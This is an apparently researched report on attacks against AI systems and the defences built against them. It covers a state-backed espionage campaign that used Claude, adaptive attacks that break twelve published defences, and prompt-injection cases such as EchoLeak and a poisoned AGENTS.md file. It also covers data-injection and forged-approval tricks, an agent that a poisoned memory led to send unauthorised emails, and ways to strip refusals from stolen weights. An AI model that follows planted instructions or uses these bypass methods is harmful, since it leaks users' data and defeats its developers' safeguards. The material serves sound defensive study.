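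The public evidence for this comes almost entirely from Anthropic. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeated the company's account in a letter asking Anthropic to testify. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, then gave sworn testimony, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Testifying under oath gave Graham a strong reason to be accurate, but he was describing his own employer's investigation.

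Anthropic did not name the victims. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a University of Melbourne article, points out that the report also left out indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attacking computers, that help other organisations work out whether the same group has attacked them. Graham testified that Anthropic shared such indicators with partners, including other frontier developers. Some outsiders may have been able to check parts of the account, but the public can't. According to The Debrief, China's Foreign Ministry rejected the accusation, saying it was made without evidence.

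Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that security researchers also doubted how much of the work the AI had done. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) included reactions ranging from calling the incident overstated to dismissing the report as "made up". Anthropic accepted part of the criticism, agreeing with outside experts in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that effective attacks of this kind still need skilled people. Graham also told Congress that the campaign had used no fundamentally new techniques.

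The claims about autonomy and the Chinese state are the hardest for outsiders to assess. The claim that the attackers got Claude to help by giving it a cover story and small tasks is easier to believe, because Anthropic is admitting that its own safeguards failed and because the method resembles attacks researchers have carried out in controlled tests.

### Classifiers and account monitoring

Because refusal training can fail, some developers add classifiers, which are separate models that sort text into allowed and forbidden. Input classifiers check the user's request, while output classifiers check the reply and can stop a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question. To train its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic writes rules in ordinary language for what is allowed and forbidden, then uses language models to turn those rules into training examples. The UK AI Security Institute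 lists these classifiers among the measures behind recent progress against misuse in biology. After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic improved the classifiers it uses to detect cyberattacks.

Running a second model on every message uses computing power and can delay the reply. False refusals may be a bigger problem, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would stop 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. The developer can make the classifier more lenient, but it will then miss more attacks.

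The institute notes that misuse is easier to block when a request has few harmless uses. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen spread more easily, but network administrators scan for weak points every day. This helps explain why the strongest safeguards protect against biological misuse, and why GTG-1002's cover story was a good choice.

A classifier may also be less capable than the model it protects, and it fails if the user and the model communicate in a language or code it can't interpret. Improving the model can therefore make the system easier to attack unless the developer improves the classifier too.

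Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, so it has a better chance of detecting a task that an attacker has split up. Anthropic also uses classifiers for this, and YARA rules, which search for text or code patterns that investigators associate with known attacks. In the GTG-1002 case, one of these systems prompted a human investigation. According to Graham's testimony, Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. It banned accounts over the following ten days as it identified them.

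By then the group had broken into several organisations. Monitoring limits how long an attacker can continue, but it can't undo earlier intrusions, and a banned user may return with a new account. Neither monitoring nor classifiers can stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers often publish very low attack success rates for their defences. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested whether these rates stay low when attackers adapt to the defence. They chose 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten dealt with prompt injection, in which the malicious text comes from a third party, but the same testing problem arises for both.

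The researchers used four kinds of attack, choosing for each defence the ones they expected to work best. They used the first, which calculated changes to the prompt from the model's gradients, only against RPO. The second used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success. The attacking model had the methods section of the paper describing the defence. In each session it made five attempts in a row, and after each attempt it received the target's reply and a score. It had 32 sessions for each test case, and the researchers updated its weights according to the scores.

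The third attack was a search modelled on evolution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote variations on earlier attempts, eight at a time, another model rated the results from 1 to 10, and the best ones became the starting point for further variations. For the last attack, more than 500 people took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place.

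| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against known injections | every case tested |
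| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Check text with a separate detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Checks text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

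Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks, and the developers of MetaSecAlign had reported 2% on the same benchmark. In the contest, participants beat every challenge. On a subset where the researchers directly compared the automated search with the human contestants, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

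MELON, a defence against planted instructions, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the outside text. The search for attacks found planted text that evaded this check by telling the agent to take the action in the first run but ignore it when summarising, so the two runs no longer matched.

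A fixed test set misses attacks like this because it predates the defence. Developers may also have used similar examples to design or train the defence, in which case the test mostly measures how well the defence handles familiar attacks. Doing well on familiar cases is still useful in many kinds of machine learning, but an attacker has every reason to look for unfamiliar ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust and can at most show that a strong attempt to break it failed.

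Automated scoring can also mislead. In tests of StruQ, the attacking model earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, without defeating the defence. The researchers checked the apparently successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases. A team that relies on another model to mark its results might count them as successes.

The experiments used different benchmarks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. Three of the four detectors were small models, and the study didn't test Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth using because they stop unsophisticated attacks. They deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, however much computation that took.

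### The rising price of a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measured how long experts need to get past a model's refusals. In every system they tested, its testers found a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful requests to a given model. In one pair of tests on biological misuse, an expert jailbroke the first model in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The second model, released six months later, took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

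The comparison involves only two models, in one of the best-protected fields, so it doesn't show that jailbreaks in general have become 40 times harder. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also said that among recent models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

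More capable models were not noticeably safer. In data from a public contest, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. Since some developers have done much better than others, the state of the science can hardly be the only reason a model is easy to jailbreak.

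These findings are compatible with those of Nasr and colleagues, because a defence can fail against a determined expert and still stop people who would give up after an hour. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. But once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, others can copy it until the developer blocks it, so the time needed to develop one matters much less if the developer is slow to respond. Some companies pay outsiders to report jailbreaks for this reason.

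The institute also argues that strong safeguards on today's leading models give governments and other defenders valuable time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. As the cost of building a model with a given ability falls, more organisations will be able to build one, and some will protect it badly.

### How repeated attempts change the odds

A low success rate per attempt can be misleading, because an attacker may try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1−p. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

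1−(1−p)^k

A defence that stops 99% of attempts gives an attacker a better than even chance after 69 tries.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The same arithmetic applies to the backdoor experiments by Hu and colleagues, which allowed 32 attempts per request. A command that appeared in only 8% of attempts would have a 93% chance of appearing at least once in 32.

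The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. Real attacks break these assumptions, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose 1% of prompts always work on a model and the other 99% never do. Someone who picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, but the formula gives 63%.

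An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, describes a benchmark in which an attacking model studies the defender's replies and changes its approach each round. The success rate was between 0% and 1% when only the attacker's first turn was counted. A low rate on first attempts therefore isn't a suitable value of p for an attacker who keeps adjusting.

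Layers of defence also work better when they fail independently. Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss only 0.25% if their mistakes were unrelated. But filters trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, and an attacker can look for wording that gets past both. When Nasr and colleagues combined several filters, they still got past them.

A developer can lower p by improving its classifiers and lower k by closing accounts. At a 1% success rate, a user has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and banning the user after 20 attempts reduces that to 18%. Bans work only if the developer can tell which attempts come from the same attacker, and a group with the resources of GTG-1002 can spread its attempts over many accounts.

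## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A model can respond to a jailbreak by refusing the whole request. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusal is a poor defence against prompt injection, because the user's own request is honest. If an assistant stops work whenever an email contains a suspicious sentence, its user's mail goes unanswered. The assistant has to ignore the planted sentence and still use the rest of the message.

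### From an incoming email to a leaked file

Suppose an attacker wants customer files from the company with the email assistant. The attacker emails the claims department to ask about a missing form, and adds a paragraph for the assistant below the question, in white text on a white background. In it, the attacker writes that an outside auditor needs the files on all claims opened this week and that the compliance team has approved the transfer, and tells the assistant to leave the transfer out of its summary.

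The next morning an employee types "deal with this morning's mail". The software fetches the email and puts its text in the context, after the system prompt and the employee's request. This removes the colour of the letters, so the hidden paragraph looks like any other. The context contains what appears to be an approved request for files, and the model's most likely next step is to search for them. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then writes a send command with the attacker's address and the files attached, and the mail program carries it out because the assistant has permission to send mail. The employee gets a summary listing fourteen answered messages.

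The attacker didn't need a password or a malicious program. The system prompt forbade sending customer files to outside addresses, but the planted paragraph described this transfer as an approved exception. A well-trained model will often follow the system prompt anyway, but the attacker can then try again with different wording.

The theft was possible only because outside text entered the context, the model acted on that text, and the assistant had both access to the files and a way to get them out. Each defence is meant to remove at least one of these four conditions.

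### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack from Aim's published account. Copilot could not send email on its own, so the researchers had to find another way to get data out, and they met a different safeguard at almost every step.

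The researchers began by emailing an employee. Microsoft used a classifier to catch injected instructions, and a direct order to Copilot would have triggered it. The researchers instead worded their instructions as a request for the employee to compile confidential project files, and the classifier let the message through. They also asked, "for compliance", that the answer not mention the email.

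The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question it seemed relevant to. Copilot's search component then retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model followed the instructions planted in the email, adding sensitive details to the end of a web address and including that address in its answer. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it recognised only the usual link format and missed one that puts the address on a separate line.

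A link leaks data only when somebody clicks on it, so the researchers had Copilot present the address as the location of an image, which the employee's program would fetch automatically to display it. The program accepted images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The researchers sent the image request through that service, which passed the secret to their server, while the employee saw at most a broken image.

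Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published the details on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral recommend, among other measures, marking outside text so that the model treats it as having no authority. A defence of this type, Spotlighting, failed more than 95% of the time in the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues. Microsoft also reportedly let customers exclude outside email from Copilot in some situations. This is a firmer barrier, but it also prevents Copilot from using relevant outside email.

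A similar email attack worked on another agent, Manus, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Manus could recognise a hidden instruction and warn its owner. But the security company Salt Labs wrote its instruction in an obscure encoding of JavaScript, a programming language, and Manus ran the code while decoding it, before it gave the warning. The developer has since patched the flaw, though for any agent whose actions can't be undone, a warning after the action comes too late.

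### Web pages, tools, memory and other agents

Much of what an agent reads comes from people its user has never dealt with. An agent comparing products for a customer reads reviews by strangers, along with parts of each web page that browsers don't display, such as comments in the page's code. The site's owner, or anyone who can post on the site, can plant instructions in this text.

Instructions can also be hidden in the descriptions that come with tools. A description covers what the tool does and what inputs it needs, and the software places it in the context so that the model can choose between tools. The publisher of a currency converter could add to its description that the model must first supply the user's latest emails. The malicious postmark-mcp connector copied mail to its publisher through a line of code, which another programmer could have found. A poisoned description works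 without such a line because the agent itself copies the emails.

Ox Security, which sells security software, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Of the connectors it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 16% ran code when installed or loaded. For flagged agent skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, the figures were 26% and zero. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't measure how common poisoned tools are in general. Ox also found that 67% of connectors ran on the publisher's own servers. A company that approves such a connector can't verify the connector's code, which the publisher can change later.

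Stored memory lets an attacker plant text long before it does harm. *Caging the Agents* (2026) recounts a test by Shapira and colleagues in which someone other than an agent's owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution". The agent's memory linked to this document, which the outsider could still edit on a website. The outsider later added "holidays" on which the agent should behave in particular ways. The agent then tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails. An administrator who inspected the memory file would have found only a link. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that different research teams demonstrated four attacks within ten days in July 2026, one of which used poisoned memory.

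Agents increasingly exchange messages with one another, for example to negotiate a booking. A malicious request is hard to spot in such a conversation because the conversation consists of requests. In an experiment called ConVerse, attackers hid malicious requests in plausible dialogue between agents. They obtained private information in up to 88% of cases and caused other security breaches in up to 60%.

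### False data, and why the SQL comparison fails

An attacker can also mislead an agent without hiding an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with email. A mail tool passes messages to the model as records with labelled fields for the sender, the subject and the body. The mail system fills in the sender, but whoever writes the email controls the body. The attacker writes a body containing the punctuation and labels that would end one record and begin another, and gives the false second record the address of another person, Alice, as its sender. An ordinary program finds one email from the attacker, but the model may process it as two, the second from Alice.

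If the employee has asked the assistant to carry out whatever Alice requests, the assistant will now follow that instruction using the attacker's data. A defence that looks for text overriding the employee's request will not detect the attack, because the false data does not override it. In tests by Choi and colleagues, planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases against state-of-the-art defences, while false data succeeded in up to 50%. The researchers also used the method to get the commercial programming agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run malicious commands, by posing as a project's maintainer in a comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

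These attacks help explain why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't work for language models. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program gives the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer named ___", and then supplies the visitor's text separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats the text only as a name, whatever it contains. A language model's context has no such gap, because instructions and data arrive as one sequence of tokens.

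SQL attackers must also reproduce the database's punctuation exactly, so a program can escape a quotation mark by putting a backslash in front of it. Choi and colleagues found that models often treated escaped marks as if they were unescaped. Even a perfect separation of commands from data would not stop the false email from Alice, because a sender's name is data whether it is true or forged.

David C suggests comparing prompt injection with a "confused deputy" instead, which is a program that someone with fewer powers tricks into acting for them. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks companies can only reduce the risk and the damage. He says they should assume that an attacker can do whatever the assistant's tools allow. If a company couldn't tolerate that, he thinks the job may not suit a language model.

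### Two arguments that the flaw is permanent

David C's pessimism is about how current models work, so it might not apply to a new kind of model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make an argument that doesn't depend on the model's design. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether someone may share information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the conditions under which it is shared. An attacker can make a forbidden transfer look proper by lying about any of these.

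Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The added sentence is a claim, not an instruction, and it may be true. If the assistant can't check it, a genuine email and a forged one can look identical, so the assistant will pay either one with the same probability p. It then wrongly pays the forged request with probability p and wrongly refuses the genuine one with probability 1−p, so the two error rates add up to 1. An assistant that rejects 98% of such forgeries also rejects 98% of the genuine requests that look the same.

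The calculation is simple and correct, but it applies only where the assistant can't tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show such cases must exist in every system. The assistant can ask the employee, or check the company's database of approvals if there is one that outsiders can't alter. Each check removes some of the attacker's options, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect attackers to move to claims that no check covers. A human clerk would have the same difficulty with a good forgery, so in this respect the problem resembles fraud, which organisations limit but never eliminate.

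Their experiments suggest that agents handle these claims badly even when there are clues. The researchers gave an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a task that didn't authorise it to send anything, such as writing a summary. Another copy of the model wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message anyway. This attacker had the assistant's system prompt and could revise its emails up to 15 times in each of three separate runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the researchers' original emails. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user. The assistant had identified the claim of authority in one of the original emails as an outsider's, but it described the forged permission as something the user had "explicitly stated".

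The researchers then sent the best emails, unchanged, to assistants running on other models. Of these emails, 92.6% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4. The tests used models from late 2025 and early 2026, under conditions that favored the attacker. An outsider would rarely have the system prompt, although the success of emails written for a different model suggests that it isn't essential.

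*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about a narrower kind of defense, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. Suppose every prompt has a danger score, and a score below 5 counts as safe. An ideal wrapper would leave safe prompts unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites, and make every prompt safe. The theorem shows that no wrapper can do all three if prompts vary continuously, with no gaps between them.

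The proof considers a series of safe prompts, with scores of 4.9, 4.99, 4.999 and so on, that get ever closer to a prompt with a score of exactly 5. The wrapper has to leave the safe prompts unchanged. Since similar prompts must get similar rewrites, it also has to leave the prompt that scores 5 unchanged. Only prompts that score below 5 are safe, so at least one prompt stays unsafe.

A prompt exactly on the line between safe and unsafe isn't a serious problem. To prove that more dangerous prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues have to assume that, somewhere near the line, the danger rises faster than the wrapper can reduce it. They also assume smoothness, which is questionable for language because deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction. Their version for finite sets of prompts doesn't need smoothness, but it shows only that a wrapper that makes every prompt safe must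 sometimes turn different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces every attack with the same error message does this, and the information it discards isn't needed.

Bhatt and colleagues list defences that their theorem doesn't rule out, including training, redesigned models, filters that reject a prompt outright, checks on the model's output and approval by a person. Most defences in use are on that list. The argument about forged approvals is therefore more serious for the email assistant, because it applies to any system that must act on claims it can't check.

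### Training and detection

Most of the prompt-injection defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated relied either on training the model to disregard injected instructions or on running a separate detector over incoming text. Later experiments help explain why these defences fail.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's detector, on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, where the sender either claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply or merely said that an automatic reply would be fine. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The test was hard because the detectors process only the email, and whether the assistant has permission depends on what its user said, which they couldn't learn by getting better at spotting suspicious phrases.

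They also tested SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model with additional training against prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, ordinary Llama still replied to about half the emails, and SecAlign replied to more than 85%. But neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 cruder injections that people had written for a public contest. SecAlign warned users about 54.6% of those injections, compared with 89.8% for ordinary Llama. SecAlign seems to have learned to ignore text that looks like a typical attack rather than to do only what the user asked.

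Spelling out the limits of the assistant's authority can do more. In another experiment, which involved no attacker, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do a task it was allowed to do and also to write to someone outside the company, which it wasn't allowed to do. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. After the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The company with the email assistant can write such a rule in a minute, though a forged approval may still get around it.

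Developers usually collect training examples by having one model attack another and keeping the attacks that work. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported a test in which a larger collection often didn't give better protection. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, summed up the result as more training attacks leaving agents easier to hijack. The researchers used two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers trained copies of each model on each collection, using two methods, and then tried three new kinds of attack on 40 tasks. The table shows how many tasks the most successful new attack hijacked in each case.

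| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for good results | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, rewarded for good results | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, copying correct actions | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Training on PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only one of the gaps is large. On Llama-8B the two collections were almost the same size, 1,783 attacks and 1,671, so those comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of having more examples. The study also compared the two trained models only with each other, not with an untrained one. Zorz notes that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them against unprotected Qwen3-4B. Even the weaker trained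 copy resisted the new attacks on more than half of them, so training on attacks probably helped.

An automated attacker that finds a working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, tends to repeat it in new words. A model trained on thousands of these attacks may therefore learn to resist only a few tricks. PIPETTE, a system built by He and colleagues, rewards the attacker for finding new ones. Attackers who could revise their attempts about 250 times still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 tasks on models trained with PIPETTE.

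Training can also make an agent less useful. Llama-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and as few as 15% afterwards, perhaps because it had learned to give up when text contained anything like an order. PIPETTE largely avoided this loss.

### Taking away one power at a time

If nobody can guarantee that the model will ignore planted text, the company can still limit the damage. In 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, described a "lethal trifecta" of powers that together let an agent leak secrets: access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of them prevents the leak. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from later that year, an agent should have at most two of three similar powers in one session unless a person supervises it. Meta's third power also covers changing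 things, such as deleting files or making payments.

The email assistant has all three powers, and each is hard to give up. Suppose the company first tries to remove untrusted text by letting the assistant process only mail from colleagues. Then neither the attacker nor any customer can write to it directly. But outside text still reaches the assistant when a colleague forwards a customer's email.

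Next, suppose the company restores outside mail and takes away private data. The assistant can still sort messages and answer general questions, but it can't tell a customer how a claim is going. The mailbox itself contains private data, such as customers' letters and perhaps password-reset links, so to remove private data completely, the company would have to show the assistant one message at a time. Even then, an attacker could make the assistant send fraudulent letters in the company's name.

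The third option is to take away outside communication, so that the assistant writes drafts and an employee sends them. This is probably the best of the three for most companies, since the assistant keeps nearly all of its uses. The company would also have to block outside images and links, along with any tool that fetches a web address, because data can leave through these too. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot could not send email, and the data left through an image.

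It could instead keep all three powers and have an employee approve each risky step. That works if the employee checks who will receive the message and what is attached. But an employee who approves two hundred harmless messages a day may not look closely at the next one.

David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its permissions should drop to that person's. A stranger can't open the company's files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either once a stranger's email is in its context. Ordinary software can enforce this by withdrawing the file and mail tools until a new session begins. The rule fails if the assistant carries notes from one session to the next, because the notes can contain the stranger's text.

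### Separation by design

A more ambitious approach lets an assistant use outside text without letting that text control the assistant's actions. In Willison's 2023 dual-model pattern, one model plans the work and can use tools but never receives outside text. A second model, which has no tools, processes that text. Ordinary software passes results between them under labels, so the planning model can have "summary 1" displayed on the employee's screen without processing its contents.

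This arrangement stops planted text from adding new steps, but the text can still change the details of existing ones. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a claim form to the address a customer gave in her last email. The planning model calls the second model to find the address. If an attacker has sent a convincing email in the customer's name, the second model returns the attacker's address, and the assistant sends the form there.

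*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a system that tries to close that gap. CaMeL would handle the same request as follows.

1. The planning model receives only the employee's request and turns it into a short program, which finds Ms Miller's last email, extracts an address, fetches the claim form and sends it.
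2. A separate piece of software runs the program line by line. Nothing in the email can add a line, because the program was complete before anyone opened the email.
3. When the program needs an address, the second model extracts it from the email. This model can return an address but can't use any tools.
4. The software labels every value with its source and with the people who may receive it. The address carries a label showing that it came from an outside email, and the form carries one restricting it to claims staff and Ms Miller's address on record.
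5. Before sending anything, the software compares these labels with the company's rules. If the address in the email differs from the one on record, it stops and asks the employee.

The last check involves no language model, so clever wording can't influence it. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a public collection of everyday tasks for agents in areas such as email, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The seven-point drop is modest, though these are the developers' own figures, and the guarantee depends on how well someone writes the rules for each tool. It also doesn't ensure that what the second model reports is true, so an attacker could still cause the assistant to give the employee a false summary.

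AgentDojo may also understate the drawbacks of defences. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that existing benchmarks mostly contain tasks that the user has fully specified in advance. A request such as "Deal with this morning's mail" is different, because nobody can write a program for it before reading the mail. They built a benchmark of tasks in which the agent must decide what to do based on what it finds, and tested eight defences of various kinds on it. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some of those that controlled the agent's actions took up to three times the usual computation, and others gave up early on complex tasks.

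The company could use strict separation for well-defined jobs, such as sending a form to an address on record, and limit the assistant to drafting replies to everything else. This would save less work than the fully automatic assistant it had in mind.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Evidence of real attacks is growing, but most of it concerns public web pages, which researchers can search. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of such attacks, used the Gemini model to sort the results, and checked the remaining cases by hand. Much of what they found was harmless, such as pranks that told AI systems to change their tone. Some businesses had planted text to make assistants recommend them, and other sites tried to keep AI agents away. A few pages contained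 instructions to steal data or delete files, but these were crude and looked like experiments.

Google found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 archive than in the November 2025 one. It didn't give the counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or many. Google also sells AI agents and protection for them, but its report hardly exaggerates the threat, since it describes most of the attacks as amateurish.

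Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) independently reached similar findings in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. Including cases from two other sources, they found about 15,300 planted instructions, around 70% of them in parts of the page that browsers don't display. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had planted 81% of the instructions, and visitors' comments accounted for under 2%. The most common instruction was to return random numbers, which looks more like an attempt to frustrate automated visitors than a crime.

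Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked, by having 13 models summarise pages that contained them. The models followed them in at most 8% of trials, and the highest rates came from smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Structure seems to help a model tell a page's main text from its hidden parts, but Choi and colleagues' attackers learned to forge it.

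Both studies started from known phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", so they would mostly have missed an attack like EchoLeak, which was worded like office correspondence. Neither could examine private mailboxes, company files or agents' memories, which hold more worth stealing. Their low counts are good evidence that crude attacks on public pages rarely succeed, but they provide very little evidence about targeted attacks.

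Reports of targeted attacks come mainly from companies that sell protection against them. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the firm Forever Security found a planted AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. Programming agents look for files with this name and follow their instructions. This one resembled ordinary engineering notes, but it directed the agent to install malware and send out the codes that keep a user logged in. The firm says it stopped the attack before it did serious damage, and that it reproduced the attack with both Codex and Claude Code. It could not determine how the file reached the Downloads folder, but suspected that a compromised website had put it there without the user clicking anything. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals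 were developing tools to attack agents this way.

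## Theft and copying of models

Jailbreaks and prompt injection target a system that someone other than the attacker runs and can keep improving. An attacker who has the weights can run the model outside the developer's control. Someone who can't get the weights may still copy much of what a model can do by asking it enough questions.

### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the results of its training without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The Greek news site Protothema now puts investment in the most powerful models at billions of dollars,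 so a thief would save far more today.

A thief who steals a model's weights still needs suitable computers and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights.

A stolen copy of a model comes without the developer's classifiers and account monitoring. Only the refusals learned in training remain, and removing them takes very little work.

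### Training refusals away

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with obedient answers. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without access to the weights, and paid less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened the model's refusals, though by less.

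Researchers got similar results with open-weight models. Simon Lermen and colleagues (2023) retrained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on a single graphics processor for less than $200, which cut its refusal rate to about 1%. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov did the same to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 30 minutes. A small amount of retraining was enough because refusal training had left the models' knowledge in place.

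Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that an attacker can skip the retraining. They ran a model on harmful and harmless requests and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gave a direction, r, that was strongly present when the model was about to refuse. They then edited each matrix W that adds to this activity:

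W' = W − r·rᵀ·W

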